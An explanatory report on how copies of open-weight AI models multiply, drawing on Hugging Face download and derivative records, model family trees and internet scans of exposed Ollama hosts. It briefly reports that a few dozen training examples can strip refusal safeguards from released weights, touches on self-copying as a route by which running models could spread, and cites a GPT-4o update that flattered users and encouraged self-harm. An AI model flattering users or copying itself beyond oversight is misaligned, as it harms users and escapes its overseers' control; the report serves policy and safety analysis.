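# How copies of openly released AI models multiply, and why stopping new releases does not remove them

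## Weights, stored copies and running instances

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has put its weights online for anyone to download. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Meta and OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China have all released models this way. Anyone who has the files can copy, alter and run them without contacting the developer. The most capable models are still closed, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, estimates that they lead the best open ones by less than a year. It is hard to say how many copies of open models exist, or what would happen to those copies if releases stopped, partly because people use the word "copies" for several things whose numbers can differ a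 hundredfold.

### What a developer publishes

Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs an enormous number of examples through the model, and software adjusts the weights until the outputs are what the developer wants. This is expensive, though the file it produces is compact. The larger of the two open models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) would fit in a good phone's storage, but the card reports that training it took 2.1 million hours of processor time on H100s, Nvidia chips that data centres use for AI.

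To use a file of model weights, a person needs a short description of the model's structure, which normally comes with the download, and a program that does the arithmetic. The training data and training code usually stay with the developer, which is why many researchers call these models "open-weight" rather than "open source". Some licences also restrict use, as Meta's Llama licences do.

Users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and receive an answer, either through a chat window or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on the developer's machines. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the altered weights stay on the developer's machines too. A model can also be available both ways. Moonshot AI published the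 full weights of *Kimi K3*, all 2.8 trillion of them, and sells access to the same model through its own API. A customer whose account Moonshot closed could still download the weights.

### What there is to count

A stored copy is a complete set of a model's weights on a storage device, whether or not anybody runs it. A running instance is a stored copy loaded onto hardware so that it can answer requests or act. A derivative is a model made by altering a released one. Fine-tuning produces derivatives, and in a 2024 report on open models the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed three other methods: merging several models into one, pruning (removing some of the weights) and quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware). Quantization needs no new training data and takes far less computing power than training a model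 from scratch.

Most people download models from a hub, a website that hosts the files. Hugging Face is the best known. A hub publishes a download count for each model, and this figure, the one newspapers usually report, is a count of file requests. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts each request for certain files in a model's folder, by default a small settings file named config.json. It even counts HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file but none of its contents, so the count can rise when nobody has downloaded the weights. The count can also miss downloads. A reply on the company's forum, under the question *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, points out that a user who downloads the weights without requesting one of the counted files adds nothing to the total.

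Suppose a developer releases a model and three parties download it. A company downloads it once, keeps the file on shared storage and loads it onto 500 servers. A software firm's automated test downloads the model every day for a year, checks that the files arrived intact and deletes them. A hobbyist downloads it once, quantizes it, deletes the original and puts the quantized version on her own laptop and four friends' laptops; two of the five people run it. The totals at the end of the year, including copies of the quantized version, are as follows:

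| | Downloads | Stored copies | Running instances | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0 |
| Automated test | 365 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hobbyist and friends | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 367 | 6 | 502 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but the three cases are ordinary. The party with 99 percent of the downloads has no copies, and the one with nearly all the running instances does not appear in the download count. No fixed ratio converts one column into another, because each depends on habits that the hub cannot observe.

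### Copying is cheap

The size of a weights file in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Eight billion weights take up 16 GB at 16 bits each and 4 GB at 4 bits. Files in the common "4-bit" formats are a little larger because they keep some of the numbers at higher precision. llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, includes a compression tool called *quantize*. The tool's documentation gives measured sizes for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights. The file is about 16 GB at 16 bits, 4.9 GB in a popular format that averages 4.9 bits per weight, and 2 GB in the most compressed format listed, which uses two bits per weight. Compression reduces accuracy, and the loss grows as fewer bits are used.

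Transfer time is a file's size in bits divided by the speed of the network line. A 5 GB file is 40 gigabits, so it takes 40 seconds at one gigabit per second. A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 500 GB and needs 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. Actual transfers are slower because few lines carry their full rated speed from end to end, and a household with a tenth of that bandwidth waits ten times as long. Even then, the larger file takes hours or a day or two. Below are some released models and the hardware needed to run one instance of each.

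| Model | Weights | File size | Transfer at 1 Gbit/s | Hardware for one running instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, quantized | 8 billion | 4.9 GB | 40 seconds | A laptop with about 6 GB of free memory |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 13.7 GB | 2 minutes | A computer with 16 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 65 GB | 9 minutes | One data-centre GPU with 80 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits | 405 billion | 405 GB | 54 minutes | Eight such GPUs |
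| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | 3.5 hours | Eight GPUs with 309 GB each |

Someone who already has the file can copy it without a network. Each model in the table, including Kimi K3, fits on a single two-terabyte portable drive.

### Running is dearer

The last column rises much faster than the others because a machine that runs a model has to hold the weights in working memory, where the processor can reach them quickly. Ordinary memory is enough for small models, but large ones need GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once and have their own fast memory. llama.cpp's rule of thumb is that a model needs as much memory as its file takes up on disk. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement about 20 percent higher, because a running model also has to keep track of the text it is processing.

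Newer designs still need all their weights in memory. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, whose weights are divided into 896 blocks, or experts, per layer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it uses only 16 of them, so only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required. As the chip maker AMD (2026) explained when it published a set-up for the model, all the experts have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones. In AMD's configuration, each of the eight GPUs holds about 205 GB of weights.

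Solaiman and colleagues calculated the hardware cost in early 2025, when an H100 GPU cost roughly $25,000. Llama 3.1 405B needed eight of them at 8 bits per weight, or $200,000 before the cost of the server. At its original 16 bits, with room for the longest texts it can handle, it needed twelve, or $300,000. Prices change, and someone with a copy can rent GPUs by the hour instead of buying them, so an afternoon's use does not require spending this much. Still, the GPUs cost far more than a portable drive that can store the model. Solaiman and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish between available and accessible models, since many people who could download the largest models have no means of running them.

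Quantization reduces the hardware needed to run a model. At 4.9 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B shrinks to 249 GB. With 20 percent added for overhead, it would fit on four 80 GB GPUs, a third of the number the full version needs. One person who compresses a model and uploads the result can therefore make it usable by people with fewer GPUs, without the developer's involvement.

Hardware therefore limits how many instances can run but hardly limits how many copies can be stored, so a count of stored copies of a very large model is a poor guide to how many are running. Someone who has stored a model that fits on a laptop can easily run it, and whether they do depends mostly on whether they have a use for it.

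### Why the developer has no switch

With a closed model, every request passes through machines that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a customer, keep a log, add a filter or replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version without users having to do anything. (The section on leaked and withdrawn models covers two closed models shut down in June 2026.) OpenAI gave up this option for gpt-oss-120b when it released the model's weights in August 2025. The paper reports more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face at the time of writing, and OpenAI cannot change or delete the downloaded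 files.

A weights file is data, like a photograph. Separate software such as llama.cpp reads it from the local disk and computes the model's output. This works offline, so the developer's servers need not receive any request that the developer could refuse.

There is also no full record of copies and running instances. The hub's servers log requests for a file, but nobody has to report a copy made from one disk to another, or an instance started in a private data centre. Developers can embed identifying patterns in the weights so that an investigator who finds a copy can tell where it came from. Making these patterns survive later modification is an unsolved problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and they only help with copies that somebody has already found.

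A developer could try to build an off switch into the model, but anyone holding a copy could disable it. A filter that blocks certain requests is a separate program, which the holder can choose not to run. The developer could instead train the model to refuse those requests, but the refusals are stored in the weights, which the holder can retrain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* estimates that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods of this kind within minutes, including methods designed to resist tampering. An expiry date or a licence check would have the same weakness, because it would have to sit either in software the holder can edit or in the weights. A developer can also publish a safer version, but it replaces the old one only where someone chooses to install it.

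### What "irreversible" means

Official bodies, researchers and developers agree that a release cannot be undone. The NTIA wrote that developers "cannot rescind access to the weights", and noted that the French company Mistral AI had released one model through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another with no central host. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" after a release. OpenAI wrote in its model card that it would be unable to revoke access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write, describes releases as one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them afterwards.

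A developer cannot recall every copy of a released model. This follows from how the files work, not from any count of copies, and it does not mean that every copy lasts. People delete models to free up disk space or move on to better ones. Withdrawal, the removal of a model by its developer or host from the place where it was published, also has some effect. The *International AI Safety Report* describes delisting by a hub as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has kept or uploaded elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute also expects a halt to downloads to slow the spread. GitHub, which hosts software and some models, told the NTIA that even for material posted publicly "the default state is obscurity", meaning that most uploads go unnoticed unless platforms and users share them. None of these sources gives figures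 for these effects.

How fast copies multiply depends on what one counts and how the copies travel. Copies can spread from a source, with each new holder getting the model from one central place, such as a hub. They can also spread between holders, when people who already have the model pass it on or prompt others to take it, which is "viral" spread in the strict sense. Self-copying, in which a running instance sets up another without a person doing the steps, would be a third route.

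The loss rate is the share of copies or instances that holders delete, shut down or abandon in a given time. How much of the stock anyone can remove depends on this rate and on whether withdrawal or the law can raise it.

Epidemiologists would model the spread with a reproduction number, which here means the average number of new copies that one copy gives rise to before it is lost. It is unclear whether that number makes sense for files that people mostly download from a website rather than from each other.

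## Hub records: downloads and modified versions

Hugging Face, the largest hub, has kept download records since June 2020, and nearly every published figure on the spread of open models comes from it. The records show how many requests a model's files receive and, in many cases, which older model a newer one derives from. They are good evidence of how quickly people take up a release and how many altered versions follow, but much worse evidence of how many copies exist. The headline totals mean little unless readers know what rule was used for each count.

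### What each total counts

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used the hub's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which probably had few users besides their developers. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million then on the hub, had 2.2 billion downloads in total.

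In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked a much smaller group of about 1,500 mainstream language models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. They left out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Counting every request to the hub's file servers, including repeats, they found that cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026.

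Part of this sixfold growth may come from the method, because Lambert and Brand filtered abnormal spikes out of the daily figures only up to July 2025. Any burst of automated requests after that would still be counted. They also give a total of "over 3 billion" for the same models and period, presumably before filtering.

Hugging Face has published three reviews of its own data so far in 2026. The August review counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models since January, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman took the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026 and added up the hub's public counts for the previous 30 days, which came to 2.81 billion downloads.

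| Count by | Models covered | Period | Counting rule | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 851,000 of all kinds | June 2020 to August 2025 | One per user per day | 2.2 billion |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | Every request, with early spikes removed | 2.04 billion |
| Hugging Face's August review | Qwen models only | 2026, up to the summer | Every request for a counted file | 2.045 billion |
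| Friedman | The 3,000 most downloaded | 30 days to 9 July 2026 | Every request for a counted file | 2.81 billion |

On these figures, 3,000 models received more downloads in a month than 851,000 models did in five years. Use of the hub grew over the period, but most of the difference must come from counting repeat downloads. The most downloaded model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model from the early 2020s. It had 255 million downloads in Friedman's 30 days, and The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August review, reports 1.55 billion in seven months. Much more likely than that many new users is that software fetches the same file again each time a new server or an automated test starts up.

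### The first weeks of a release

Lambert and Brand also recorded each model's cumulative downloads at fixed intervals after its release. The table gives their figures for five large models and the average daily downloads calculated from them.

| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | Per day, days 1–7 | Per day, days 8–30 | Per day, days 31–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 429,000 | 2.7 million | 10.3 million | 61,000 | 99,000 | 127,000 |
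| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million | 52,000 | 176,000 | 62,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 10.4 million | 14,000 | 57,000 | 150,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 90,000 | 385,000 | 1.1 million | 13,000 | 13,000 | 12,000 |
| M2.1 (MiniMax) | 93,000 | 246,000 | 372,000 | 13,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

A developer who regrets a release has very little time to withdraw it before others have copies. If only one in a hundred of the first week's requests for gpt-oss-120b came from someone who fetched the whole file and kept it, more than 4,000 stored copies would have existed by the seventh day.

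The five models do not share a growth curve. If a model spread mainly by each new holder prompting others to get it, daily downloads should rise roughly in step with the number of copies already out, until most people who might want one had it. Daily downloads of gpt-oss-120b rose for a month and then stayed close to 125,000 for the next five months, reaching a total of 21.5 million at 180 days. That looks more like a fairly stable population of people and machines downloading from one source. Interest in M2.1 faded within weeks. Downloads of Kimi K2.5 were still accelerating at 90 days, which fits word of mouth but would fit equally well if a popular program had adopted the model or a few companies had put it into their automated systems.

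Downloads can also surge late. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads in its first 90 days, which Lambert and Brand considered weak for its size. By 23 May 2026 it had 16 million. We cannot tell from the hub's counts who or what caused the increase.

New releases account for very little of the hub's downloads. In *Four weeks of open weights*, lvwerra (2026) tracked fifteen notable models published between 16 June and 14 July 2026, the largest with 952 billion weights. Their original pages together had 4.3 million downloads over 30 days. Friedman's 3,000 models had about 650 times as many over almost the same period.

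### Hub growth and concentration

Counting from March 2022, when Hugging Face began recording creation dates, the hub took more than 1,000 days to reach a million models and only 335 to add the second million, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), which described the curve as exponential. Since then, growth has looked closer to linear. The hub added its second million at about 3,000 models a day, and in the first seven months of 2026 the number of public models grew by about 2,500 a day, from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, on the figures in The AI Wire's summary. By the end of November it had passed three million, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn review. These counts include only models still on the hub, so slower growth could reflect more deletions as well as fewer uploads.

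The August review found that 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5 percent of models had 99.2 percent of all downloads. The first figure is difficult to reconcile with earlier data. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025, whereas the August 2026 percentage implies about 426,000. A lifetime total should not shrink, and Longpre and colleagues used the stricter rule on repeats, so the two counts must be measuring different kinds of request, possibly because the public counter misses people who never fetch one of the files it counts.

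The best-known figure on concentration has a similar problem. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues gave the same percentage for 2,875 models, the number of different models that appeared in the weekly top 200 over 265 weeks. Hugging Face seems to have confused the length of the weekly list with the size of the whole sample. Downloads were still very concentrated, since 2,875 models were about 0.15 percent of those on the hub. In Friedman's snapshot, the top ten models had a quarter of the downloads among the 3,000, and the top hundred had just over half.

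The most downloaded models are mostly small and old. Models with fewer than a billion weights had 83 percent of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion had 1 percent. In August 2026, none of the 25 most downloaded models had been published that year, and 13 dated from 2022. Yet the spring review, citing Choksi and colleagues, reports that engagement with a model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

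Both findings can be true, because software keeps downloading the model named in its code after people lose interest in that model. Longpre and colleagues give the example of automated tests for vLLM, a program for running models on servers. The tests download OPT-125M, an old and very small model that hardly anybody uses. The researchers counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation to keep such traffic out of their popularity rankings.

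Old models still appear in the download charts, but this is weak evidence that old stored copies survive, because a download may come from a test system that uses the model for a minute and then discards it. That system would stop working if the hub removed the model, while someone who downloaded it in 2022 and kept it would be unaffected.

### Which way the errors push

Repeated requests push the count above the number of stored copies. The effect is strongest for small models, which are quick to load in a test. It is also strong for models with a new internal design, which programmers use to check that their software can handle it. Lambert and Brand observe that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly for this reason. Some users also download a model repeatedly to improve its ranking, according to Praas, Balland and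 Ríos (2025) in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*. They add that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 do much better once the count excludes repeats.

Other repeats come from the way downloads are counted. A compressed model often comes as a set of GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp reads, with one file for each level of compression. According to *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, each GGUF file counts separately, so a user who tries four levels adds four downloads. Coding agents, AI programs that write and run software, now also request files from the hub. Anthropic's Claude Code made 44.4 percent of the agent requests that Hugging Face identified in July 2026. Limiting the count to one download per user per day removes only some of these repeats, because an automated test that runs daily still adds one download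 each day.

Caching, by contrast, makes download counts understate use. Cloud companies and other large users keep popular models in a cache, a local store that saves fetching the same file twice, so a single download may supply thousands of machines. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from other hubs, such as ModelScope in China. A download of a compressed version from somebody else's page does not count towards the original model unless a researcher reassigns it, as Longpre and colleagues did for some of their analyses. Their totals are also too low because they include only models that were still public when they collected the data.

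Lambert and Brand give an example of heavy use with few downloads. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests on to models running at many different companies. Xiaomi published MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was producing 27.2 percent of the text that OpenRouter's leading open models processed. There was no comparable rise in its downloads from Hugging Face. Llama shows the reverse. It was still second in cumulative downloads in March 2026, with 476 million, although its share on OpenRouter had been zero since August 2025. (OpenRouter supplied data only for each month's ten most used open models, so "zero" may just mean eleventh place or lower.)

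Lambert and Brand nonetheless conclude that all the usage data they could find correlates strongly with downloads. That may hold for broad trends, such as the rise of Chinese models, but it does not hold for the number of copies. Overcounts and undercounts are unlikely to cancel out, because they affect different models. A small model that many test systems load probably has many times more downloads than stored copies, while a very large model that a few cloud companies serve to the public could have far fewer downloads than running instances.

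Developers' own download totals add to the uncertainty. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, nearly 50% more than Hugging Face had counted over a slightly longer period. Downloads from other hubs may explain some of the gap. In a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users describe Hugging Face's public lifetime counters falling from one day to the next. A reply suggests treating the drops as corrections, though nobody in the thread could say what Hugging Face was correcting.

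### Counting derivatives

Derivatives are easier to trace than downloads because each one on the hub is a separate upload with its own page. Constellation Research quotes the August review's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google models. Here too, the total depends on what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". Alibaba's figure in August was more than 300,000. By November, the hub's count had passed 170,000.

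The pace has been steady. From January to July 2026, users added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day, or about one every seven or eight minutes. If derivatives prompted further derivatives in a chain reaction, the daily number should have risen, and it barely did, even though Alibaba kept releasing new models for people to alter. (Researchers have fitted growth curves to the derivative counts of individual models, which the section on copying by people covers.)

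Both companies and hobbyists make derivatives. Most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were built on Chinese models. The third-largest source of derivatives in the August review, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account. Unsloth publishes compressed versions of other developers' models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, so many of the derivatives counted under its name are ultimately based on Qwen models.

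Some of the derivatives counted are spam. Lambert and Brand attribute most of a spike in June 2024 to it, even though they had already excluded derivatives with five downloads or fewer. The count probably misses a larger number of derivatives, because it includes one only if its uploader names the parent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, found 741,419 links from one model to another among the 2,556,240 models on the hub on 3 February 2026. At most 29 percent of models therefore named a parent, and the true share is lower because a merged model names several. The rest include models trained from scratch and an unknown number of derivatives whose uploaders did not name a parent.

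The parent tag records whether a derivative is a fine-tune, a merge, a quantized version or an adapter (a small file of changes to apply to the original weights), but not the purpose of the change. A fine-tune that removes a model's refusals gets the same tag as one that teaches it legal vocabulary, so these totals don't show how many versions have had their safeguards removed. Searching model names and descriptions would find only the versions whose uploaders say what they did.

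### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the parent tags to build family trees for the whole hub, which then had 1.86 million models. One example, the tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 147 members in five generations. The original had eighteen children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

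This tree's wide top is fairly typical. Laufer and colleagues measured the shape of each tree by its structural virality, the average number of links between any two members. The measure stays just below two when every derivative comes straight from the original, and rises as the chains get longer. They found low values for many trees, which means these models spread largely by broadcast from one source, though some chains ran to nearly 40 generations.

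Their counts of fine-tunes give a rougher but more concrete estimate. They found 191,072 links from parent to fine-tuned child, 40,922 chains from grandparent to grandchild and 10,965 from great-grandparent to great-grandchild. They gave each fine-tune only one parent, so each chain ends in a different model. About 21 percent of the fine-tunes with a recorded parent therefore also had a recorded grandparent, and about 6 percent had a great-grandparent. The 79 percent without a recorded grandparent came directly from a model that had no recorded parent.

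The children are also spread very unevenly among parents. If each parent had three, there would be about 191,000 pairs of siblings. Laufer and colleagues counted nearly 120 million, which is possible only if a few parents have thousands of children each. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, had the most.

This evidence suggests that models spread from a source more than between holders, at least when people alter them and upload them again, but it is not conclusive. Someone who fine-tunes an intermediate version may name the famous original as the parent, which makes the tree look flatter than it is. A person who uploads ten successive versions of a model, each listed as derived from the one before, adds ten generations to the tree without the model reaching anyone new. The trees also start afresh for each model size in a release, which splits some families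 that a developer would regard as one.

Laufer and colleagues then compared the recorded traits of parent models with those of their derivatives. Licences changed in 15 percent of 320,065 cases, with a clear tendency to move from restrictive to permissive terms. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms. Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which impose no such conditions. Some of these changes may break the original terms, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Someone who finds a model two generations later may not see the original developer's restrictions.

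A child's model card, the page that describes a model's abilities and risks, was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards that were labeled as automatically generated. Children's cards also listed fewer languages, with a shift towards English. The models may still handle the other languages, since Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions, not abilities. Siblings generally resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, because people who fine-tune a model tend to change its description in the same ways.

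### Smaller files and more places to find them

Lambert and Brand left GGUF and similar re-uploads out of their derivative counts because they wanted to measure which models developers build on, and quantizing a model does not add to what it has learned. But these re-uploads matter at least as much as fine-tunes to how copies multiply, since they let a model run on cheaper machines.

Demand for quantized models has risen quickly, from 1.1 percent of downloads in 2023 to 12.2 percent in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. The August review found that the number of models listed as GGUF had grown by 464 percent in seven months. GGUF models now include versions of models with about 2.8 trillion weights. When a developer offers a compressed version, users can strongly prefer it. Z.ai's GLM-5, for example, had 8.1 million downloads in 90 days across all the formats that Z.ai published,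 and the 8-bit version alone stood at 7.9 million on 23 May 2026.

Most compressed versions are made by someone other than the developer. Qwen had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models on the hub in August 2026. Some accounts that specialise in this work are now bigger distributors than the developers. One of them, lmstudio-community, repackages models for LM Studio, a desktop program for running them. Longpre and colleagues found that it had 16.4 percent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek and 4.6 percent for Qwen.

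If Alibaba deleted every Qwen model from its own account, more than 28,000 GGUF conversions would remain on other people's pages, and most of them could run without the original. The number of derivatives overstates the number of alternative sources, because some derivatives are adapters, which contain only the changes and are useless without the original weights. The alternative sources are also all on one website, Hugging Face, which could remove them even where Alibaba could not.

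### What the records leave out

The hub's records can show when copies are made but not when people delete them from their own computers, so they cannot be used to calculate a loss rate. Deletions from the hub itself are also hard to study, because data collected on public models misses those already removed. Tracing them requires taking regular snapshots and comparing them. Lambert and Brand have recorded the hub daily since July 2025, but they have used the data to study adoption.

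Hugging Face has no record of private transfers either, but it does hold more detail about requests for models than it publishes. According to its *Hub documentation*, organisations on the most expensive plan can buy anonymised logs of every request for their models, with the time and type of each. A developer with these logs could separate full downloads from queries and estimate how many different users made them, but could not see what those users did next.

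Wang and colleagues tried to get closer to measuring actual use by studying Spaces, small applications that people host on Hugging Face for others to try in a browser. They found 667,817 links between Spaces and models, but only a small minority of models had any, and the models used in many Spaces were not necessarily those with many derivatives. Spaces are mostly public demonstrations, so they show little about what runs inside companies or on home computers. To count running instances, researchers have had to search the internet for the machines that host them.

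## Internet scans: copies found running

Ollama is a free program that downloads open models and runs them on the user's computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and anyone who finds the address can request a list of its models. Security researchers have used such requests to count machines that run open models.

*Silent Brothers* gives the most detailed count. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published it in January 2026 with Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines. Over 293 days, roughly March to December 2025, they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. A host here means whatever answers at one internet address.

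That total includes every host that appeared, however briefly. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports about 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025. The gap between the two figures allows a rough estimate of how long a host stays reachable.

### How the scan works

*Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company of that name scans the internet. Each day, its machines send a short message to about 200 commonly used ports (numbered channels on a computer) at every IPv4 address, the older and still dominant type. They cover the other 65,000 or so ports over about nine months. When something answers, a second program identifies the software. Censys rechecks each known service at least once a day and drops it from the map after 72 hours without an answer.

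The observations were very unevenly distributed. The table gives SentinelLABS's shares, with the middle row and the last column calculated from them.

| Hosts | Share of hosts | Share of observations | Observations per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen more than 100 times | 13% | 76% | 241 |
| Seen 2 to 100 times | 51% | 23% | 19 |
| Seen once | 36% | Under 1% | 1 |

About 23,000 lasting hosts therefore make up most of those that can be found online on a given day, while most of the 175,108 hosts were online only briefly.

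### Who runs the models, and which ones

SentinelLABS found 56 percent of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it sorted the same data into broader groups, 32 percent were on telecom and residential networks and another 32 percent were with the largest cloud companies. It considers both results accurate, so the share of hosts in people's homes is quite uncertain. Between 16 and 19 percent of hosts did not fit any category. China had about 30 percent of the hosts and the United States just over 20 percent, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*.

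Hosts at small cloud providers tended to stay online and to have a model running when the scan reached them. Hosts on home and telecom networks held more models on average but ran them less often. SentinelLABS infers that these hosts' owners collect models over time and switch the machines on when they need them.

The models were much less varied than the networks. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common families, in that order, whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts, almost a quarter of the total. People were still keeping Llama on their own machines, although it had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten by August 2025.

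The 4-bit formats made up 72 percent of the quantizations observed, and 16-bit formats made up 19 percent. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, was on 48 percent of hosts. In Censys's one-day count, about three quarters of the models running took up less than 5 GB, and about 1 percent took up more than 50 GB. Most of these hosts were running models small enough to fit on a laptop, so the scans provide little evidence about the largest open models.

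### How long a host stays

If the number of exposed hosts held steady at 21,100 throughout the 293 days, then 21,100 were there at the start and the other 154,008 arrived later, at about 526 a day. In a steady population, the number present equals the number arriving each day multiplied by the average stay in days. Dividing 21,100 by 526 gives an average stay of about 40 days. Since as many hosts would leave as arrive, about 2.5 percent would disappear each day.

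The total number of observations averages 41 per host and about 24,700 per day. If Censys recorded each reachable host once a day, the average host was reachable for 41 days and the September count was fairly typical. But SentinelLABS treats observations and days online as separate measures, so some hosts may have been recorded several times in a day, and the close match between the daily average and the September count could be partly luck.

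The estimate is sensitive to some of its assumptions and not to others:

| Assumption | New hosts per day | Average stay | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady population of 21,100 | 526 | 40 days | 2.5% |
| Half of the "new" hosts are known machines at new addresses | 263 | 80 days | 1.2% |
| Population grows from 10,000 to 32,000 | 564 | 43 days | 2.3% |
| Only 10,600 of the hosts on a given day are genuine | 561 | 19 days | 5.3% |

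Changing addresses are probably the largest problem. Censys identifies a host by its address, and many home internet providers give customers a new address from time to time, so one computer can look like a series of short-lived hosts. We do not know how often this happened, and the figure of half is only an illustration. Cloud companies also reassign addresses from one customer to another, which can make two machines look like one.

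Even if the population tripled over the period, arrivals would exceed departures by only about 75 a day out of more than 500.

The last row is about honeypots, decoy machines that security companies set up to attract and study intruders. Over half of the 21,100 hosts were on a single Amazon network, and over 70 percent of the Amazon hosts offered at least 49 services. No host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were decoys, removed every host with more than 45 services and was left with about 10,600. SentinelLABS does not report removing decoys from the longer study. If its total of 175,108 includes decoys, the number of genuine arrivals is lower and the 19-day figure is too short.

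An average of 40 days also describes few of the hosts. If every host had the same 2.5 percent chance of disappearing each day, about 8 percent would last more than 100 days, and they would account for about 29 percent of the days online. In the study, the 13 percent of hosts seen more than 100 times accounted for 76 percent of the observations. Far more hosts also appeared only once than a uniform daily chance would predict. A single loss rate therefore overstates how quickly established hosts disappear and understates how quickly new ones do.

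Even so, repeated scans can show roughly when a running instance starts and stops, which download records cannot. Researchers can therefore at least measure the loss rate used in the equations for self-copying models.

### When a host disappears

A host can drop out of the scan without losing its copy of the model. The owner may have switched off the computer, turned off the setting that made it reachable from the internet, or received a new address. In each case the weights are still on the disk, and in the last two the model may still be running. But when a customer stops renting a cloud server, its disk is usually wiped, which deletes that copy, though the customer may have others.

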